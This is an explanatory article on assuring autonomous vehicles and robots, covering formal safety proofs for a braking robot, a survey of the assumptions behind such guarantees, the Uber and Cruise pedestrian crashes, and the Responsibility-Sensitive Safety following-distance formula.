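# Safe autonomy: how researchers try to assure self-directing vehicles and robots

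## What safe autonomy is and what its guarantees depend on

Safe autonomy is the study of how to justify confidence in machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world with little human control, such as driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and self-docking spacecraft. Many of the researchers come from control theory, robotics and formal methods (the mathematical analysis of software and machines), and some of the work is called assured autonomy. Their results usually guarantee that a machine will not do a certain kind of harm if certain conditions hold for the machine and its surroundings, and much of the difficulty lies in those conditions.

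Such a machine is technically called an autonomous cyber-physical system, meaning that its software senses, decides and acts on the physical world with little or no human control. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, adds that the system pursues its goals "within delegated and bounded authority". The term excludes software that only advises. For instance, the collision-warning equipment on airliners displays an advisory to climb or descend, but the pilots fly the aircraft.

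### The autonomy loop

A warehouse robot carrying parcels down an aisle has to avoid a box that has fallen in its way. A laser scanner measures distances and a wheel counter measures speed (sensing). Software uses those readings to estimate that an object is 4 metres ahead and the robot is moving at 2 metres per second (perception). Further software chooses a path, perhaps going round the box or stopping short of it (planning), and computes the motor and brake commands needed to follow that path (control). The brakes then slow the robot (action), which changes the position and speed from which it takes its next scan. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and because of it, the accuracy of one part measured on its own is weak evidence of the whole machine's safety. For example, detecting an object half a second late may be harmless at walking pace but disastrous at high speed.

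Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call this division into parts the modular approach. The alternative is end-to-end design, in which one neural network turns camera images into steering or throttle commands. Ellis and colleagues judge the modular approach more common in industry and government vehicles, and easier to inspect because a human can tell what each part is for. However, AIAA points out that designers may describe the parts in different formal languages, using logic for the switching between modes and differential equations for the low-level control, and that each layer has its own assumptions.

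A learning-enabled component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers use them mostly in perception, because nobody can write down rules that pick out a fallen box from an array of pixels. The lack of such rules also makes these components hard to check. Properties concerning meaning ("there is a box here") typically have no analytical form for a proof to work on, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. Testing cannot cover every possible input either. Ellis and colleagues calculate that a colour image of only 256 by 256 pixels can take $16{,}777{,}216^{65{,}536}$ different values.

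Relying on a good score on test images also assumes that future images will resemble them. A difference between the data used in design and the data met in operation is called distribution shift. Components that learn by trial and error can also learn a different goal from the one intended. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a programmer who thinks that a simulated agent has learned to travel to a goal square, when it has learned to travel to a green one. The goal was always green in training, so the two behaviours looked identical.

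### What counts as safe

Safety is easy to confuse with reliability and security. The survey *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) defines safety as staying within a safe set without violating constraints. It defines reliability as keeping up the guaranteed behaviour with high probability despite random failures, and security as preserving integrity, confidentiality and availability against adversaries. A robot can be safe but unreliable if it halts harmlessly every time its scanner drops out, or reliable but unsafe if it consistently applies the wrong braking threshold. An intruder who feeds the scanner false distances exploits a security flaw and may also cause a safety failure. Usage varies, however. Participants at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* counted resistance to adversaries as one kind of safety, and some would call a system unsafe if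 people merely perceive it as unsafe.

The most common formal definition of safety uses sets of states. A state is a list of the quantities that matter at one moment. The robot's state consists of its gap $d$ to the box and its speed $v$. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) begins with a constraint set $\mathcal{C}$, which contains the states that the designer permits (here, those with $d > 0$). A safe set $\mathcal{S}$ is a part of $\mathcal{C}$ such that, from every state in $\mathcal{S}$, some choice of controls keeps the system in $\mathcal{S}$ from then on.

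$$\mathcal{S} \subseteq \mathcal{C}, \qquad \forall x \in \mathcal{S}\ \ \exists\, \mathbf{u}:\ \mathbf{x}(\tau) \in \mathcal{S}\ \text{ for all } \tau \ge 0$$

Most of the subject concerns the difference between the two sets. Suppose the robot can brake at $b = 2$ m/s². From 2 m/s it needs $v^2/2b = 1$ metre to stop. If it is still moving at that speed with 0.6 metres left, it violates no constraint, but no command can prevent the collision. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that looks acceptable now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. The robot's safe set is therefore $d > v^2/2b$, which is smaller than the constraint set and shrinks further as the speed rises.

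A robot that never moves satisfies this definition, so designers often also require the robot to reach a goal while avoiding danger. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved such a property for a robot that must stop inside a zone around a waypoint. The zone must be wider than $V_g\varepsilon + V_g^2/2b$, where $V_g$ is the approach speed and $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between two control decisions. At 1 m/s, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ seconds and the brakes above, that is 45 centimetres. In a narrower zone, the robot could overshoot before its software could react. Reaching a goal also depends on how others behave, since a person who keeps stepping into the robot's path can block it indefinitely.

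Some requirements unfold over time and fit no fixed set. Temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold, what must eventually happen and in what order, can express them. "Whenever a person enters the aisle, the robot comes to a standstill within two seconds" becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{person in aisle} \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\ v = 0)$$

where $\Box$ means "always" and $\Diamond_{[0,2]}$ "at some moment in the next two seconds".

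The remaining meaning is statistical: the rate or probability of harm stays below a limit. It can be an observed figure, such as miles driven without an accident, or a bound derived from a model of chance events. For bounds that rest on data Li and colleagues recommend a statement with two layers:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\Pr_{\Omega}[\text{guarantee}] \ge 1-\alpha\,\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability is over the trips the robot might make, and the outer one is over the data sets the engineers might have collected. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at least 999 trips in 1,000 go well, unless the data collection was among the unlucky 5 per cent. A worst-case guarantee allows no exceptions for unlucky trips or data, but it has to set limits on the disturbances it covers, and it does not apply outside those limits.

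### Techniques before and during operation

Researchers separate design time, before the system operates, from runtime, while it operates. Assurance techniques differ in when they act and in what they produce.

| Technique group | When it acts | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Design time, ahead of the other techniques | A precise statement of what the system must or must not do |
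| Formal verification | Design time | A mathematical proof that a model meets the specification in every case covered, or a case in which it does not |
| Falsification and testing | Design time, including trials before release | Concrete failures that engineers can reproduce, or a record of trials passed |
| Safe learning | Design time, during training | A learned component whose training took safety into account as well as performance |
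| Runtime monitoring | Runtime | A warning that a specification or an assumption no longer holds |
| Runtime assurance | Runtime | A safe action in place of a dangerous one |
| Safety cases | Begun at design time, kept up to date in service | A structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use |

None of these methods is enough on its own. Tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. Falsification, an automated search for violations, is more likely to find them because it focuses on conditions where failure is likely. Formal verification covers every case in the model, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the system. *Science of Safe AI* observes that runtime monitors lack ground truth. For example, a monitor that watches for missed obstacles has no independent list of obstacles to check against. Ellis and colleagues,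 who sorted the techniques by stage of a system's life, found that most of the research concerns development, with less on evaluating finished systems or looking after them in service.

The later cases rely on runtime assurance, which usually takes the form of a safety filter. Wang and colleagues describe this filter as a combination of a backup controller that can keep the system in its safe set, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a rule for intervening. In the warehouse, the backup controller applies full braking and the monitor compares the measured gap with a threshold. The rule may switch to the brakes at the last safe moment, which leaves the main controller in charge for as long as possible but can produce jerky motion when that controller keeps moving the system toward the limit. Or it may compute the smallest correction that keeps the proposed action safe, which gives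 smoother motion but requires a calculation every cycle.

### From a proof about a model to a claim about a robot

What threshold should the monitor use? Mitsch and colleagues derived one and proved it correct. They modelled the robot as a hybrid system, in which software makes decisions at separate moments and the robot moves continuously in between. At each decision the software may brake fully, stay put if the robot is already at rest, or accelerate if the gap passes a test. Simplified to a straight line and rearranged, with $a$ for the maximum acceleration, the test is

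$$d > \left(v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}a\varepsilon^2\right) + \frac{(v + a\varepsilon)^2}{2b}$$

The formula covers the worst case before the next decision, in which the robot accelerates for the whole of $\varepsilon$. The bracket is the distance it covers in that time, and the last term is its braking distance from the higher speed it has then reached. With $v = 2$ m/s, $b = 2$ m/s², $a = 1$ m/s² and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ seconds, these distances are 0.42 and 1.21 metres, so the software may accelerate only when the box is more than 1.63 metres away.

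The proof uses induction over the robot's decisions to show that the condition $d > v^2/2b$, which defines the safe set described earlier, always holds. A robot at rest and clear of the box satisfies it. While the robot brakes, the gap shrinks at rate $v$, and so does the braking distance, since $\frac{d}{dt}\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{v}{b}(-b) = -v$, so the margin between them stays constant. The robot accelerates only when the test has shown that there is enough room. So if the condition holds before a decision, it also holds afterward, and the gap never reaches zero. Mitsch and colleagues checked the full two-dimensional version, including curved paths, with the theorem prover KeYmaera. They left $a$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ as symbols so that one proof covers every robot of this type.

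All of this concerns a model. To say when it concerns a robot, Li and colleagues distinguish four things: the model $m$; the offline artefacts $x$ used in design, such as training data and calibration logs; the real system $w$; and the environment $e$ in which it operates. An abstract guarantee $\hat{G}$ is a property of the first two, an operational guarantee $G$ a property of the last two. An assumption $A$ is a condition on the whole combination $u = (w, e, m, x)$, and it has to be something that could turn out false. The relation between them is

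$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". If the model has the property, and the assumptions hold, then the real system has the property.

For the warehouse robot, $m$ is the hybrid model, $x$ is the log of brake tests from which the engineers took the value of $b$, and $\hat{G}$ is the theorem. $A$ combines several claims about one robot on one floor: the brakes slow it by at least 2 m/s², the motor never accelerates it by more than 1 m/s², the software decides at least every 0.2 seconds, the box lies still, the scanner reports the box's position correctly, and the robot starts from rest. $G$ is the guarantee the warehouse owner wants, that this robot will not hit the box.

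If the floor is wet and the tyres slip, the real braking might fall to 1 m/s². A robot that accelerates at the last moment the test allows then reaches 2.2 m/s and needs 2.84 metres in all to stop, but it has barely 1.63. It hits the box at about 1.6 m/s, even though the theorem is still true and the code is still correct. A scanner error can also cause a collision, even with perfect brakes. If the box is half a metre nearer than the reading, the robot hits it at about 1.4 m/s. A false assumption does not always lead to a crash. On the same wet floor with the box 10 metres away, the robot would stop in time, but the theorem would no longer be a reason to expect that.

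Engineers can make a guarantee hold in more conditions by assuming less, but the robot must then be more cautious. If they put the wet-floor value $b = 1$ into the formula, the required gap rises from 1.63 to 2.84 metres. The guarantee then holds even after a spill, but the robot moves more slowly and keeps farther from obstacles. When obstacles move, a stronger guarantee requires more assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues proved passive safety, which means that the robot is always at a standstill if a collision occurs. For that they needed only an upper limit on the speed of the obstacles, but a robot could satisfy it by stopping right in front of a forklift. Their stronger notion, passive friendly safety, also requires the robot to leave the other party room to stop. For a forklift that travels at 3 m/s, brakes at 3 m/s² and takes a second to react, that room is 4.5 metres. This guarantee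 therefore also depends on knowing how well forklifts brake and how fast their drivers react.

A proof cannot check those assumptions. Mitsch and colleagues say that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. The AIAA white paper makes a related distinction between verification, which checks whether the builders built the system correctly, and validation, which checks whether they built the right system for its intended use.

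### What 104 papers assume

Because guarantees depend so heavily on assumptions, it matters which ones researchers write down. Li and colleagues read 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance) and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They used grounded theory, a social science method that derives categories from the material. They first marked every passage that stated a guarantee or a condition for one, looking for phrases such as "given" and "provided that" as well as the word "assume". They discarded unfalsifiable conditions, such as an environment that "behaves reasonably". They then tagged each passage, merging and splitting tags until new passages fitted the existing ones easily, and ended with 14 tags for assumptions and nine for guarantees. They grouped the 14 assumption tags into four categories, and coded a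 sample of 10 to 20 per cent twice to check consistency.

One assumption can carry several tags, so the shares below are fractions of the 637 tag assignments, not the 423 assumptions. The examples come from the warehouse robot.

| Category | Share of tags | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations of motion describe the robot accurately |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The box stays where it fell |
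| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes deliver at least 2 m/s² |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The scanner reports the nearest obstacle correctly |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, accounting for 27 per cent of the guarantee tags. Yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety guarantees than for claims about feasibility or performance. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare throughout, even in papers whose systems included such networks. Researchers tended to treat a network as just another smooth function. Many safety guarantees also held only if the system started in certain states.

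Researchers seem to be explicit about the mathematics but say little about how it connects to the sensors. If so, their effort is poorly distributed, because learned components are mainly in perception, and tests and monitors won't cover an assumption that nobody has stated. One exception, which Li and colleagues single out, is a controller by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay (2021). Its safety proof holds only if, out of every fixed number of consecutive measurements, no more than a stated number go missing, which an engineer can check against a log file.

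The figures support weaker conclusions than their decimal places suggest. A share of tags measures how often authors mention something, and one sentence about a perfect sensor can matter more to a guarantee than ten about the equations. Li and colleagues warn that their broadest tag, system abstraction, which makes up 35.5 per cent, may include assumptions that belonged under sensing, perception or neural networks, which would exaggerate the imbalance. Their search terms and their requirement for explicit guarantees probably favoured papers about modelling and verification over papers about perception or deployment. They excluded research on security, real-time scheduling and human interaction. They also studied publications, where page limits shorten lists of assumptions, and the engineers who deploy such systems may keep fuller lists.

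Their modest remedy for the sensing gap is to state the bounds on noise, delay, missing data and missed detections that a guarantee needs, and to report how the result changes as those bounds tighten or loosen. For the warehouse robot, some of these bounds are easy to include. A scanner error of at most 5 centimetres, for example, adds 5 centimetres to the required distance. A learned detector that overlooks one box in 10,000 is harder to handle, because the formula has no term for a box that the software never registers, and extra distance can't make up for the miss.

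## Two driverless-car accidents and the open problems they expose

A learned detector can overlook an obstacle, but perception can also fail when software misinterprets what the sensors have registered. This happened in two accidents on American roads, where the sensors registered the pedestrian several seconds before the car struck her. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Investigators reconstructed both accidents almost second by second.

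### Tempe, March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a Volvo XC90 that it had fitted with an experimental driving system. The car drove a fixed loop of public roads with an employee supervising from the driver's seat. On the night of 18 March it was travelling at about 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman walked a bicycle across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

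| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (by laser scanner) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
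| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in traffic. An unknown object had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but with each reclassification the software lost the positions that would have revealed her movement. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same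 investigation, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. In any emergency the software held back the brakes for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

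Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. At 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², longer than the time remaining. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, immediate braking within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only to 30–35 mph, compared with about 22 mph under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash.

The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up with 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to react in time. It named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew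 from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed video from the camera facing the driver's seat.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for ranking conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

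### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise car had nobody on board. After California suspended its driverless permits, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from their two reports.

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were side by side at a traffic light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first, which took 2.6 seconds. In that time the car more than doubled its speed, because its learned predictor forecast that she would be out of the lane when it arrived. The forecast was right, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

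Oncoming traffic then blocked her, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. By 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that could lead to a collision, but it did not account for the possibility of two other road users colliding. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The Cruise car lost track of her 2.0 seconds before impact and afterwards detected her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 6.6 metres ahead of it. Exponent calculated that braking at that moment would have prevented the Cruise car from hitting her. The command to brake came half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

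The front bumper struck her and a front wheel ran over her, but the software registered a side impact. The bodywork hid much of her from the laser scanners at that range. The car was programmed to seek a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop, so it tried to pull over. It stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath. It dragged her 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph, until her trapped body made a wheel spin and the software responded to the abnormal motion by stopping. If the wheel had not spun, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that, according to Exponent's report, the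 car also had its own location wrong.

Contractors at a remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, while it was dragging the woman. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco did not have a clear account until 3.45 the next morning, when an engineer found the evidence in the contractors' data. Quinn Emanuel, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. Internet problems probably spoiled the video in three meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The company's one-day and ten-day reports to the federal road safety agency also omitted it, although employees said the agency had received the full video within hours of its meeting.

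California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had intended to disclose the dragging, but the firm did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the department saw. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

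### The open problems

Uber's system reported no sensor or system faults during the trip, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car. Both cars behaved roughly as designed, so testing each component against its own design would probably have missed the danger.

Uber's design left out pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and Cruise's left out collisions between other road users. Engineers can add a missing case once they know about it, as Uber did after the crash. The open problem is that nobody has a procedure for showing that no cases are missing.

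Perception has no precise specification to test against. A requirement to "recognise pedestrians" does not specify the distance, how steady the label must be or whether a person pushing a bicycle counts, and the answers depend on how the rest of the software uses the label. Uber's planner could have handled the wrong class if it had kept a continuous record of position and speed, which engineers can specify and measure. Because it reset that record whenever the class changed, switching between two labels did more damage than one consistently wrong label might have done.

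The Uber accident was more foreseeable than the Cruise accident. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators regularly met pedestrians crossing mid-block and were trained for such encounters, but the designers had failed to handle them. In the Cruise accident, another car threw a pedestrian into the next lane, a rare event that some Cruise staff called an "insane hypothetical". Developers can't collect examples of every such event or write a rule for each. Koopman argues that they don't need to, because the warning signs were more ordinary than the outcome. A pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane, or a collision a few feet away, is a good reason to slow down whatever happens next.

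Reasonable rules can also combine badly. Delaying braking for a second makes some sense if an alert supervisor is ready to act, and pulling over is sensible after a scrape along the side. But each rule depended on a person or another part of the system doing its job, and nothing checked whether that was happening while the car was moving.

Human supervision was the weakest of those assumptions. The NTSB cites research finding that people are bad at watching for failures in automation and get worse as failures become rarer. In San Francisco the humans were paying attention but had no time, because they needed a few seconds to connect and the car waited only a twentieth of a second.

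Evidence gathered before a change may not apply afterwards. Uber's move from two operators to one removed a second observer and gave the remaining operator more to do. After the crash, Uber dropped the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result may not hold on roads like the one in Tempe. Investigators did not blame a software update for either accident, however, so the accidents are weaker evidence on this problem than on the others.

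Both cases involved organisational failure. When its car crashed, Uber's group had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cruise kept its fleet running after its accident, which its chief executive called an extremely rare edge case. A regulator deciding whether a fleet may stay on the road depends on the company for information about what went wrong, and technical assurance is of limited use if the regulator does not receive it.

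### How the list compares with the field's own

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research in the United States. It identifies several of the same problems: open environments make every part of assurance harder, the lack of clear, usable requirements is a significant bottleneck for verification, and the handover between machine and operator is an additional source of failure. It also says that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which is the difficulty with Uber's tests at 25 mph. But none of its 13 main findings deals with safety management inside a company, which these two accidents suggest is a serious gap. The closest is a call for stronger links between industry, regulators, researchers and the public.

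*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) divides most of the specific challenges into external and internal ones. The external challenges include unpredictable surroundings, components whose workings engineers cannot inspect, and the evidence needed to satisfy certifiers and the public. The accidents illustrate all of these to some degree. The internal challenges come from how developers build the system. Explicit rules, for example, are often easier to understand and verify than machine learning, which usually scales better.

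The Tempe crash complicates that contrast. The one-second pause and the discarding of earlier positions were design rules that a reviewer could have read and questioned. Transparency makes such a review possible, but someone still has to do it and needs a requirement to check the rules against.

Some challenges in the two workshop reports did not arise in either accident. Nobody attacked either car, and neither investigation found a weakness inherited from open-source software or a supplier, which Topcu and colleagues list as a concern. The accidents also don't illustrate concerns about privacy, jobs or whether the benefits and harms of autonomy fall unevenly across society. Neither involved a team of robots that reorganises itself during a mission, one of the internal challenges that Farrell and colleagues describe. Their case studies also include drones in mines and underwater vehicles.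 Both work without satellite positioning, and the underwater vehicles also have poor communications. Both accidents happened on city streets, so a list of problems drawn from them is biased towards road traffic and failures that injure somebody in public.

### Would better machine learning have prevented the accidents?

There is a good case that a better classifier alone would have prevented the Tempe crash. Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds ahead, which would have prevented the crash. Even the old software could sometimes project a pedestrian's path from her observed speed if it classified her as a pedestrian continuously. With a better classifier, the pause in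 braking and the supervisor's phone might therefore not have mattered.

A similar argument applies to the San Francisco accident. A system that kept track of the woman after the Nissan hit her could have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane. One that recognised the legs in its side camera's images would have had a clear reason to stay still. On this view, the other safeguards only make up for poor perception, and developers should focus on improving perception.

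The replay doesn't isolate the effect of better learning, because some of the other changes in the September version were to the design rules. The NTSB records that this version kept the earlier positions of reclassified objects, allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block and no longer held back the brakes, among other changes. Uber also ran the replay itself, on an accident whose details it already knew, which further weakens the evidence.

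A deeper objection comes from systems safety, the branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and organisations fail together. Better perception was only one of several changes that could have saved the woman in Tempe. Even with the same poor classifier, she might have survived if the software had kept her earlier positions, if the Volvo's emergency braking had been left on, or if the supervisor had watched the road. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and held that the danger depended on the layers of protection around it, several of which Uber had removed or weakened.

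The dragging in San Francisco had an even simpler remedy. Koopman proposes that a car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. The car would only need to know that it had hit something, and the Cruise car had registered an impact, though it located it on the wrong side. However, stationary cars block traffic, and the city had already criticised Cruise for that. Preventing the first impact would still have required better tracking or a slower approach.

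The claim is plausible for both collisions, and strongest for Tempe, but it is a poor guide to design. Developers learn which perception error mattered only after an accident, and the next accident will probably involve a different one. Better perception may also make human supervisors less effective, because they pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. If Uber had improved its classifier and changed nothing else, its supervisors would have had fewer mistakes to catch, but they would probably have been less likely to catch each one.

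## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: defining a safe distance by formula

The Uber and Cruise cars behaved roughly as designed, so judging their designs requires an independent standard. A verifier, whether an engineer or a theorem prover, can only compare a machine's behaviour with a specification. That specification cannot simply be "do not crash", because no car on a public road can guarantee it. A driver in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with cars ahead, behind and on both sides, has no sure way to avoid a neighbouring car that swerves. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, use this example in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* to reject absolute safety as a goal.

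They also reject a purely statistical requirement. They estimate that each hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

A third option comes from the law. Under the duty of care in tort law, people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, but courts and custom decide what counts as reasonable. Jack Weast of Intel, in slides for NIST, the US standards institute, describes the unwritten rules of driving as flexible and culturally dependent. A verifier needs a more precise standard to check a vehicle against.

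### Five rules

The 2017 proposal, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is one mathematical reading of the duty of care. A car must never cause a crash, and must make up for reasonable mistakes by others. In plain words, its five rules are:

1. Leave enough room to stop if the car in front brakes hard.
2. Do not cut in so sharply that other drivers cannot react.
3. Do not insist on your right of way. A driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.
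4. Take care where something may be hidden from view.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do it, even if that means crossing a lane line.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted formal rules that matched human judgements of blame but still let cars keep up with traffic. A car that changed lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust would be very careful, but it would block the road in most cities.

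The rules also had to be checkable. In the introductory paper *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), each formal rule pairs a condition on present speeds and distances with a response. If the condition holds now, carrying out the response keeps the car safe later. The software therefore needs limits on what other drivers might do, but it does not need to predict their actions.

### The following distance

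The first rule concerns a car at speed $v_r$ following another at speed $v_f$ along a straight single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating.

The rear car's stopping distance is the one in the warehouse robot's test, with a response time $\rho$ in place of $\varepsilon$. The car covers up to $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ before it starts to brake, where $a$ is its greatest acceleration, and at most $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$ afterwards, where $b_{\min}$ is its weakest braking. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$, so it travels at least $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ before stopping, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The required gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

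$$d = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

The maximum with zero prevents a negative answer when the front car is much faster.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, about the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, with $\rho = 1$ second, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². The required gap is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. That is 2.8 seconds of driving, while a common rule of thumb is two seconds. Changing one assumption at a time, except in the last row, gives very different gaps.

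| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 56.5 m |
| Rear car may brake at only 2 m/s² | 117 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car responds in 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| Both cars brake at exactly 6 m/s² | 28 m |

Half of the original gap comes from not knowing how well either car brakes, as the last row shows. The rear car's weakest braking matters most, and halving it more than doubles the distance. If an engineer assumes 4 m/s² when the true figure is 2, the formula gives a gap of 56.5 metres, and in the worst case the rear car hits the stationary front car at 15.6 m/s (35 mph). Assuming 2 m/s² is safer, but it leaves a gap of nearly six seconds, which other drivers will probably fill.

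Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. They want regulators to set the parameters, because each one determines what a human or robotic driver may assume about everybody else.

### When the gap is too small

Once the gap falls below $d$, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must remain stopped. In the earlier terms for safety filters, the formula is the monitor and the proper response is the backup controller.

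The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction over dangerous episodes. Before the rear car sets off, it has hit nothing, and it may set off only when the gap is safe. A collision cannot happen until the gap falls below $d$. At that moment, the rear car still has enough room to carry out the proper response, even if the front driver does the worst that the assumptions allow. The episode therefore ends with either a safe gap or the rear car at a standstill, and the same argument applies to the next episode. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to confirm this result for motion along the lane, and derives Python code from the verified model for tests in simulation.

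The argument assumes that:

- the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ and never rolls backwards;
- the rear car responds within $\rho$, accelerates by no more than $a$ meanwhile, and then achieves at least $b_{\min}$;
- $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$;
- the rear car knows the gap and both speeds;
- nobody cuts in between the two cars at an unsafe distance.

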